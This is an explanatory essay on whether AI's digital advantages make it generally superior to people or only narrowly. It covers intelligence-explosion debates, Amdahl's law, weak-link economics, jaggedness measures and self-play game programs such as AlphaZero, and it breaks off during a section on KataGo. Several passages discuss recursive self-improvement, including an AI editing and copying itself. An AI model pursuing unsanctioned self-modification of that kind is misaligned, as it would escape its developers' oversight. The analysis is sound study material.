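# Whether AI's digital advantages add up to general superiority over people or stay narrow

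## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, are programs that learn from large amounts of text and other data and can attempt almost any task a person can put into words. In 2026 such models proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists both results among several similar ones. Yet on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 delivered acceptable work only 41.3% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the other models in the same table scored near 20%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,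 tried six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's own index of general capability.

People draw opposite conclusions from this. On the cumulative view, the kinds of thinking AI already does better than people will improve one another (better programming leads to better experiments, which lead to better models) until AI surpasses people broadly and dependably. On the narrow view, AI will be superhuman only at certain kinds of task, and people will stay ahead or still be needed in the rest.

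The two views are incompatible, and both could be false. Suppose developers gather training data for one occupation after another until a system outperforms people at nearly everything, but learning one skill never helps it with another. The narrow view would then be wrong about the outcome, and the cumulative view would be wrong about the cause. AI might also outperform people on average at every task but still fail too often for anyone to let it do any of them unsupervised.

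Whether AI is superior to people also depends on which people it is compared with. Genewein and colleagues call a system "superintelligence" only if, on virtually all tasks, it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, which is a much higher standard than outperforming the median adult.

### What software can do that a brain cannot

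A digital advantage is something a mind in software can do that a brain cannot. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorts these advantages into hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and the handicaps of human thinking that a machine might escape. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten, five of hardware and five of software, and AI Impacts reprints the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

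Serial speed is how fast a system can carry out steps that each depend on the one before. Bostrom compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a microprocessor that runs at about two billion cycles a second, or ten million times faster. But this compares components, and a model uses an enormous number of processor cycles to produce one word, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much faster a machine would think. Still, Sotala points out that even a mind only 10% faster would gain more than a month over a year.

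Running many copies in parallel helps only with work that splits into parts. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, someone who searches the internet at ten times normal speed finds a fact in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Sotala quantifies this limit with Amdahl's law. If a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel on *n* processors, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times faster. When nine-tenths of the job can be divided, a thousand processors make it about ten times faster, and a million barely improve on that, because the remaining tenth is a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. The law assumes a job of fixed size, but Sotala adds that extra processors often let people tackle a larger problem in the same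 time.

A person needs two or three decades before doing productive work, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy a trained program exactly, without training the copy. Genewein and colleagues note that the copy can include the program's memories as well as its code, and that the owner can pause, restore or delete copies as demand changes. Copying also duplicates defects, so if a model misreads floor plans, its copies will misread them too, probably in the same way.

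AI systems can also share what they learn. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program that synchronise their databases every hour, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. This requires a common format for memories, which two differently built systems may lack. Genewein and colleagues describe how identical models can also pool the numerical corrections that training produces, but warn that a record of someone else's experience is sometimes not enough to learn how to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines speed, copies and pooled learning in its example of an AI researcher with the equivalent of a million years' study of a branch of mathematics that is five years old.

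Another advantage is that a digital mind's design can be edited. Sotala describes a digital mind that makes thousands or even millions of altered copies of itself, tests them, and deletes those whose changes did not help. Bostrom expects digital minds to have dedicated machinery for programming or business strategy, comparable to what the brain has for vision. The cumulative view relies heavily on this advantage, which is among the least certain because it depends on minds being easy to understand and modify. Sotala concedes that improving intelligence may be slow and difficult if it is a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it.

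The two lists also include larger working memory (people hold four or five items at once), freedom from fatigue, and copies that all pursue the same goal. Sotala suggests that an AI might never have human biases, which was easier to suppose in 2012 than it is now that models learn from human writing. Some differences may favour people. Genewein and colleagues mention that brain-like analog computation could use less energy, and they discuss Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep abstractions because they can take in and pass on so little information at a time.

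Bostrom distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general domains. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Serial speed leads to the speed form and copying to the collective form, but neither leads directly to the quality form.

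*Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom as answering that the three forms are good at different tasks at first, but each could eventually produce the others, so their indirect reach is the same. This is close to a small-scale version of the cumulative view. But the argument depends on a speed superintelligence already having the whole range of a human mind, which it has by definition. Speeding up a system with half that range makes it work faster in that half, and the dispute is over whether it would then gain the other half.

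### Loops, checks and training

A cognitive loop is a repeated cycle of proposing an answer, testing it and keeping what works. A cook runs one when tasting the soup, adding salt and tasting again, and a programmer runs one when hunting for a bug. Digital advantages matter most when the test is quick, because software can then repeat the loop thousands of times while a person completes it once.

A checkable task is one whose result somebody can judge quickly, cheaply and accurately. Solving a sudoku is an example. Choosing a school for a child is a judgment task, because years pass before the result shows and the parents may still disagree about it. Much work falls in between. A clerk can verify the quotations in a legal brief within an hour, but not whether the brief will persuade the judge. Commissioned freelance work is also hard to check. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI reviewers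 in place of human ones on the Remote Labor Index, the AI reviewers overrated one model's success nearly threefold, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. A proper review meant opening the files in specialist software and looking at them as a paying client would.

Checking matters so much because of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a grader scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. For programming, the grader can be another program that runs the code against a set of tests, so practice is inexpensive and almost unlimited. For a judgment task, the grader is either a person, who is slow and expensive, or another model, which may be wrong. When a grader mistakenly gives bad attempts high scores, training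 makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

Transfer occurs when training on some tasks improves performance on others. Learning Spanish, for example, makes it easier to learn Italian but doesn't improve someone's driving. If practice on checkable tasks makes models much better at judgment tasks, transfer is a mechanism that supports the cumulative view. If the benefit extends only to similar tasks, developers need another way to make models broadly capable.

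An agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. A plain chatbot would offer advice about arranging a trip, while an agent searches for flights, compares prices, fills in the forms and deals with a rejected card. This work requires many skills, and one weak skill can ruin the result.

That is why jaggedness matters. A system is jagged when its level compared with people differs greatly from task to task. A pocket calculator is an extreme case because it outperforms everyone at long division but can't do most other tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure jaggedness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. For each task, they take the gap between the model's score and the human average and divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. The jaggedness index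 is the spread of those results across tasks.

In the worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in competition mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above in mathematics and 0.47 above in visual reasoning. The index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics. Two tasks can only illustrate the method, and the mathematics comparison group is made up of experts. The version of the index used in the example also counts anything beyond three standard deviations as three, so it would rate a model ten above people in mathematics and three above them in everything else as perfectly smooth.

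Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning may increase jaggedness by pushing models towards specific goals. They expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning at its weak spots and remove them.

### Three meanings of "general"

"Generally superior" can refer to breadth, meaning the range of tasks a system can do. It can also refer to reliability, meaning how consistently the system succeeds over repeated runs, in changed conditions and against deliberate attempts to make it fail. Or it can refer to the ability to learn tasks that nobody prepared the system for. People arguing about AI often shift between these meanings.

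*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out "Levels of AGI" as a grid of performance against generality. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The grid's examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
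| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None |

The bottom row is useful here because it shows that a system can be superhuman without being general. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence better than the world's top scientists, but it does nothing else. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may perform far better on some. A model that proves theorems at a superhuman level but botches floor plans would be a general system, rated by its performance on most other tasks.

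The grid does not specify which tasks count or how many a system must master. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five degrees instead. The "general" column also requires both a wide range of tasks and the ability to learn new skills, while reliability counts only as part of performance. It is better to consider range, learning ability and reliability separately when weighing evidence.

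A model that scores 60% over a thousand varied tasks might do six hundred of them correctly every time and the rest never, or it might do each task correctly in three runs out of five. The breadth score is the same in both cases, but an employer who knew which six hundred tasks were safe could hand them over for good, whereas if failures were scattered over every task, somebody would have to check all the work. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that repeated runs of one task can give wildly different results, particularly when the task is complex and has many steps.

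Breadth is also poor evidence of the ability to learn. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. He argues that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general reasoning ability. A traveller who has memorised phrasebooks in forty languages has this kind of breadth. Tests of learning itself would help, but Burnell and colleagues, who count learning among ten faculties that a general system needs, find large gaps in existing tests. They also insist that tests of mental faculties cannot replace trials on the actual work.

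The inference also fails in the other direction. Stockfish plays chess with great consistency and does nothing else, and a quick learner on the first day of a job is still a beginner. Of the three, the ability to learn would most strengthen the cumulative view if AI had it in full, because AI could then use its time and copies to gain breadth. Morris and colleagues similarly suggested in their 2023 paper that a system able to learn new skills might move up the levels faster.

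The evidence helps answer two questions. The first is whether strength in one kind of task brings strength in others, and the second is how far that strength holds up in long, messy or repeated work. Theory, the history of game programs, AI's results in mathematics, training experiments and the statistics of benchmark scores mainly help answer the first. Timed comparisons with experts, measurements of reliability, workplace data and AI companies' own records help answer the second.

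## What theory predicts: accumulation and bottlenecks

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the cumulative view. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". A commentary on Sotala's paper at IEET, an institute for technology ethics, points out that the premise requires the machine to already outperform people at everything involved in designing machines. Speed and copying help only if they contribute to those abilities.

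Present models surpass people at some tasks but not others, so applying the argument to them takes more steps. The first is the claim that skills share components, so that a better way of noticing one's own mistakes, for example, helps with both contracts and chemistry. Second, a developer can give the improvement to every copy of a model at once. Third, the output of one loop improves the others: faster code allows more experiments, experiments lead to better training methods, and better-trained models write better code and produce practice material for later models. Finally, each round of improvement must lead to another that is at least as large.

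Only the copying is a plain fact about software. Loops can clearly feed one another to some extent, but how much must be measured. The shared components and the size of each round are assumptions, and most of the theoretical dispute is about them.

### A loop that feeds itself

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about these assumptions in blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky went further than the cumulative view, arguing that a single AI would probably at some point improve so fast, within weeks or even hours, that it left the rest of the world behind.

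Yudkowsky explains the mechanism with a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same $10 every year, so the total rises in a straight line. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest, the total *y* grows exponentially, in proportion to its own size (d*y*/d*t* = *my*). On his account, human brains have stayed roughly constant while knowledge accumulated. An AI that rewrote its own methods of thinking would also be reinvesting in its ability to think.

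Reinvestment doesn't guarantee growth. In a nuclear pile each neutron leads to *k* further neutrons on average, and Yudkowsky contrasts *k* = 0.9994 with *k* = 1.0006. After ten thousand generations, a thousand neutrons have become two or three at the lower value and about 400,000 at the higher. He also gives examples of software whose self-improvement stopped. An optimising compiler, which makes other programs run faster, can speed itself up only once. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Doug Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, made a few useful revisions and then stopped improving.

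Self-improvement could produce steady growth, between a stall and an explosion, under a wide range of diminishing returns. If the rate of progress rises with the square root of ability, for example, ability climbs from 1 to 36 in ten units of time and to 121 in twenty. Any power between zero and one gives the same kind of growth, with a percentage rate that falls over time. Yudkowsky therefore went too far in concluding that self-improvement should either stall or explode because anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He also doubted that anyone could describe a self-improving AI by solving equations like these.

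Yudkowsky's best evidence for shared components is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the two lines split only about five million years ago, which is little time for evolution to build complex new machinery. Yet only humans do science. Yudkowsky infers that modest changes to a common mechanism improved nearly everything at once. He adds that brain evolution does not seem to have become harder, since the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it.

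So small changes have probably produced broad gains at least once. It is much less clear that any particular improvement in AI, such as greater skill at proofs, will do the same. In *3rd discussion*, notes from a later exchange with Yudkowsky, a critic named Richard objects that the argument relies on one powerful abstraction and overlooks how messy such abstractions become in the real world.

### Thousands of small insights

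Hanson preferred to argue from history. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team built the mouse and a working hypertext system, and demonstrated both in 1968 alongside video conferencing. This was close to a self-improving loop, run by people who understood what they were doing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson thinks this is because useful tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few big ones, and a large community of builders and users has to supply them.

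Hanson thinks minds are like cities. New York is a good city because of countless particular things in it, so a planner with a better street layout and an empty patch of desert could not outdo it. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a definite function. Hanson argues that humans became dominant and chimpanzees did not because language let people pass on and accumulate culture, an explanation that doesn't require a large difference in brain design. If he is right, ability consists mostly of content (facts, routines, strategies), and getting better at one thing leaves ability at most other things unchanged.

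An audience at the trading firm Jane Street voted before and after the 2011 debate. Support for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 to 32 and support for Hanson's fell from 40 to 33, so the debate mainly made people undecided.

Hanson still expects machines eventually to hold most of the world's intelligence, and he thinks the economy may grow much faster as a result, so he isn't defending the narrow view. But he doubts that one project could do this alone and quickly. Language models haven't settled the argument about components. Their training method is fairly compact, which fits Yudkowsky's view, but it works only with an enormous quantity of human writing, much as Hanson would expect.

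### Whether any intelligence is general

François Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" rejects the idea of a general ability that a machine could simply have more of, because he thinks every intelligence is specialised. Human intelligence is specialised for being human, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on surroundings. He points out that children who grow up without human culture cannot acquire language later, and that people with extraordinary IQs do not achieve extraordinary things in proportion. He concludes that a better brain in the same surroundings would accomplish little, and compares the attempt to speeding up a conveyor belt in the hope of raising a whole factory's output. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the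 essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Yudkowsky replies that people differ very little from one another compared with how much a machine could differ from all of them. The failure of the cleverest chimpanzee to build a rocket was no evidence about what humans could do. He grants that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but says this may take three days rather than three decades. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in three days and reached a level far above any person's. The logic is sound, but a program can simulate Go completely and play as many games as needed. Chollet's point still holds where experience arrives only at the speed of the outside world, as it does in testing a new drug or a new school.

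In a later post, Chollet described intelligence as a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so improving it is like making a ball rounder. Towell quotes the post in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* and calls it mostly wrong. An upper bound would support the view that AI's advantages stay narrow only if people were already close to it, and the ball comparison gives no reason to think they are.

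Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky responded with the example of Laplace's rule for predicting coin flips. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) on the next flip, or about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing. But in a world with biased coins, it learns any coin's bias, whereas a rule that always predicts 73% heads is right for only one bias. Laplace's rule is thus more general over the problems that actually occur. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it gives equal weight to problems that never occur.

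Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, also use the theorem in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They call human generality an illusion that persists because people cannot see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess by the standard of ordinary software. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had objected that a brain is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that because all three are limited, people can manage only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That may well be so, but the question here is whether AI will surpass people at the things people do, all of which fall within that fraction.

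Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about resources is stronger. A system that spends a fixed budget on one task should beat a system that divides the same budget among many. Training on several tasks can also cause negative transfer, in which learning one task worsens performance on another because the two compete for the same capacity. They conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be left to different AIs. But a generalist that loses to the best protein-folding program may still beat every human biologist. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a broad system could match the specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself. The goal they recommend, a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, would make AI broadly superior.

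In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that broad ability will come from the AI industry as a whole rather than from any single system. He describes AI development as the production of services, such as translation or engineering design, each with its own task. Developing new services is itself a service that AI can increasingly perform, so improvements lead to further improvements across many systems, and none of them has to rewrite its own code. Drexler expects the range of services to become comprehensive and their performance superhuman. He therefore shares the cumulative view's forecast for AI as a whole, but expects most individual products to stay narrow. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that the abstract model still fit quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything" he anticipated. A single language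 model can translate, program and draft letters, so the boundaries between services are less tidy than his scheme suggests.

None of these writers predicts that AI will permanently remain below people in most kinds of work. Their objections are about where broad ability would come from and how many obstacles it faces.

### Amdahl's law

The rule that limits parallel processors applies to any job in which only one part gets faster. If a share *p* of the working time speeds up *s*-fold and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

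S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and programming and 20 days of waiting for a laboratory. An AI that does the thinking and programming 1,000 times faster finishes that part in about two hours. The project still takes just over 20 days, so it goes about five times faster. If the thinking and programming had taken 95 days and the laboratory five, the project would go about 20 times faster.

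| Share of the job that speeds up (*p*) | 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The ceiling is 1/(1 − *p*), and a job reaches half of it when *s* equals *p*/(1 − *p*), which is only 4 when *p* is 80% and 19 when *p* is 95%. Beyond that point, extra speed soon adds almost nothing. In the 80-day example, going from a thousand times faster to a million saves another two hours, whereas moving ten of the laboratory's 20 days into the fast part halves the length of the project. Extra speed still helps when *s* is low. With 99% of the job in the fast part, raising *s* from ten to a thousand makes the whole job nearly ten times quicker. But digital advantages are often factors of thousands, and at that scale *p* matters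 far more than *s*.

Yudkowsky accepts this kind of limit. In his reply to Chollet, he guesses that processors a thousand times faster would speed up AI research by a factor of five at most, and that researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed it up by a factor of 50. Under Amdahl's law, those speedups would mean that computing takes up 80% of the work and thinking 98%. These shares total more than 100%, so they cannot both describe the same fixed division of labour. They make sense if researchers rearrange the work, and Yudkowsky expects that people who thought so fast would choose less grandiose experiments to get results sooner.

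### Weak links

The team might use all 100 days to attempt something larger instead of finishing sooner. It could do 80,000 days' worth of thinking around the same 20 days of laboratory work. How much its results improved would depend on how far thinking can replace experiments.

Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For two equally weighted inputs, A and B, output is

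Y = (½Aʳ + ½Bʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The elasticity σ measures how readily one input replaces the other. When σ is 0.5, *r* is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/A + 1/B). With one unit of each input, output is 1. Raising A to 1,000 increases output to 2/(0.001 + 1), or 1.998. A thousandfold increase in thinking therefore only roughly doubles output, and no further increase could raise it above 2.

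The answer is very sensitive to σ. The same thousandfold increase raises output by about a quarter when σ is 0.25, roughly 17-fold when it is 0.9, and about 266-fold when it is 2. The scarce input puts a ceiling on output only when σ is below 1. Anyone who uses the formula to predict a bottleneck is therefore assuming that the inputs are poor substitutes, and needs some evidence for that assumption.

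The economist Charles Jones uses computing to illustrate bottlenecks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his remark that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is nowhere near 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he explains that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert.

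*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies a weak-link function to the American economy, with many tasks in place of two inputs. Machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had kept improving at that pace but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023. Most of the gain came from giving machines more tasks (*p*), and fairly little from making them better at the tasks they already had (*s*).

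The exact figure deserves some caution. The paper is a preliminary draft. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool when each task became automated, a step they call heroic. They also assume that σ is below 1. They cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, but explain that this differs from substitution between tasks once firms can respond by automating more.

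### When the slow step changes

Both formulas treat the slow step as fixed, but in practice people try to shorten or replace it. Suppose the laboratory's 20 days consist of ten experiments of two days each. If the extra thinking lets the team choose two experiments that answer the question, the laboratory work takes four days and the project goes about 25 times faster, above the supposed ceiling of five. Sometimes the team can replace the step altogether, as when AlphaFold's predictions take the place of some laboratory measurements of protein shape.

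The team can also automate the slow step next. If each round of development automates 80% of the remaining work with a thousandfold speedup, the automated share goes from 80% to 96% to 99.2%, and the whole job runs 5, 24 and then 111 times faster. Amdahl's law holds whether these rounds come quickly or slowly. If every round takes a year, progress is explosive. If the first takes a year but each later round takes five times as long as the one before, because the remaining work is harder, the third ends after 31 years.

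One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* gives a small example of a bottleneck that largely went away. AI systems could already summarise a book well enough for a presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google's image generator became able to draw a whole slide with legible text. The article borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for a single weakness that holds back the rest of a system. AI companies have every reason to concentrate on such weaknesses, but some are hard to fix. The article's example is memory, since models do not permanently learn from new tasks as they work.

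Its other examples show why the kind of bottleneck matters. With suitable support, GPT-4.1 took two days to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are painstaking summaries of medical studies. People would have needed about 12 years of work. The AI could not open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data, so a person still had to deal with the gaps. If that took just 1% of the original work, about six weeks, the speedup would fall from more than a thousandfold to less than a hundredfold. An AI agent with an email account might well fill those gaps itself. In drug trials, however, patients take time to recruit, treat and monitor whether a person or an AI runs the trial. That delay limits how much good even a brilliant AI chemist can do, but it isn't evidence that human chemists are better. A bottleneck supports the view that AI's advantages stay narrow only if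 people do the slow step better or others insist that a person do it.

Economists' forecasts need the same care, because physical limits can slow the growth of output even if AI surpasses people at every kind of thinking. The forecasts do suggest that growth depends heavily on the path of *p*. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues historical patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but only after the last weak links are gone. Real income can't be infinite, so the model breaks down at that point.

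In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers. The forecast is higher mainly because it assumes earlier automation. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links.

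Both views are consistent with this algebra. On the cumulative view, *p* keeps rising because AI gets better at the remaining steps too, or finds ways round them. On the narrow view, *p* levels off, probably once AI has automated most checkable tasks. These are the easiest to automate because AI can get plenty of practice at them, and the work left over would consist more and more of judgment tasks. Whether *p* can keep rising after that depends largely on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to judgment, which the formulas don't cover.

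## Game programs that surpassed people at one task

Few tasks are as easy to check as a board game, and a program can play itself millions of times without waiting for anything in the outside world. Most of the important results date from 2016 to 2024, but they are still the clearest record of what digital advantages achieve when no slow step limits them.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. As Dean (2026) explains in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, the program combined learned pattern recognition with a search through possible continuations. The part that suggested moves first learned to imitate about 30 million human moves. At that stage it won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older program. After more than a million games against earlier versions of itself, it beat Pachi 85% of the time.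 Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone.

### The self-play loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Their program, AlphaZero, starts from random play and repeats four steps:

1. A neural network takes the board position and produces a probability *p* for each move and a number *v*, its estimate of the result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win).
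2. A search explores continuations from that position. It favours moves that have a high *p*, that have led to good positions, or that it has seldom tried. How often it tried each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself, choosing both sides' moves from π, and the rules give the actual result, *z*.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring *v* closer to *z* and *p* closer to π. Formally, it minimises (*z* − *v*)² − π·log *p*, plus a small penalty on large internal numbers.

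The loop works because the search's move probabilities, π, are usually better than the network's, *p*. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a 5% chance of being the right move, but the search finds that it leads to checkmate and raises the figure to 70%. Training then moves the network's estimate towards 70%. In later games the search starts from that higher estimate and can look further ahead.

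AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, the champion shogi program, in under two. The training used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. In 100-game matches, the trained program lost no games to Stockfish and eight to Elmo. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better positions to examine.

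AlphaZero's method worked in all three games almost unchanged. Silver and colleagues kept the same network design and settings, adjusting only the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, calls this surprising and credits AlphaZero as the first program to be both general and strong. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game from random starting numbers, so no skill carried over between games, even from chess to the closely related shogi.

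MuZero extended AlphaZero's method by learning its own model of what follows from each action, so it can search without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained that model to predict only what planning requires: the next move, the likely outcome and any immediate reward. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a record for average scores on 57 Atari video games. For each video game, it trained for 12 hours on 20 billion frames of play, about ten years' worth at the console's normal speed.

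Even so, somebody had to supply a game that ran fast and kept score. The same is true of most of the method's later uses. Dean reports that the general MuZero approach improved video compression at YouTube by about 4% and memory allocation on chips by a similar amount. Versions specialised for one problem, such as chip layout or sorting routines, brought gains of 5% to 30%. These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared closely, but they fit Goldfeder and colleagues' argument that specialising improves performance.

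### What more computation buys

Elo ratings are the usual measure of players' strength in these games. A player rated *D* points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points. This is 64% for a lead of 100 rating points and 91% for a lead of 400.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grows with training computation in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, or roughly 150 per doubling. A player with twice its opponent's computation wins around two-thirds of the games.

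Suppose one Hex program trains for a day and its rival trains for longer on the same hardware, each with the best network size for its training time. With two days of training, the rival leads by 150 points and wins about 70% of games by the formula. Ten days give it a lead of 500 points and 95% of games, and 100 days give it 1,000 points and 99.7%. The first nine extra days add as many points as the next 90, and day 101 would add about two. At this rate, machines that are thousands of times faster still gain a great deal, but each further gain of the same size takes more computation than the last.

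Andy Jones offers a simple possible explanation for this. If each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two-thirds of the time. Extra computation would then give a player more chances to find the better strategy. Jones acknowledges that the match between this model and the game results may be a coincidence.

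Skill at Hex also has a limit. On the 9×9 board, a program reached almost perfect play after about three hours on one graphics card, so more speed could barely improve it. Each additional row multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven, so an 11×11 board would need 49 times as much if the trend continued. Neumann and Gros (2022) found the same logarithmic pattern in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

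Chess ratings understate gains in playing strength because strong players draw so often. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew 72, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 100 points. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

The benefit of extra thinking time also depends on how well a program can predict the consequences of its actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer searches improved MuZero's play much more in Go than in Atari games, where the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulated continuations per move. They suspect that its internal model of the Atari games was less accurate. Speed helps less when a system's model of its surroundings is inaccurate, as it is in most work outside games.

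### Weak players that beat a superhuman program

Elo ratings rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Research on KataGo, a free Go program trained in the style of AlphaZero, showed that this assumption can fail badly.

In ordinary play, the Go program KataGo is much stronger than any person. *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026, but only with a two-stone head start and with KataGo limited to 20 seconds a move. The head start was worth about 17 points of territory, according to a match report in the newspaper 羊城晚报.

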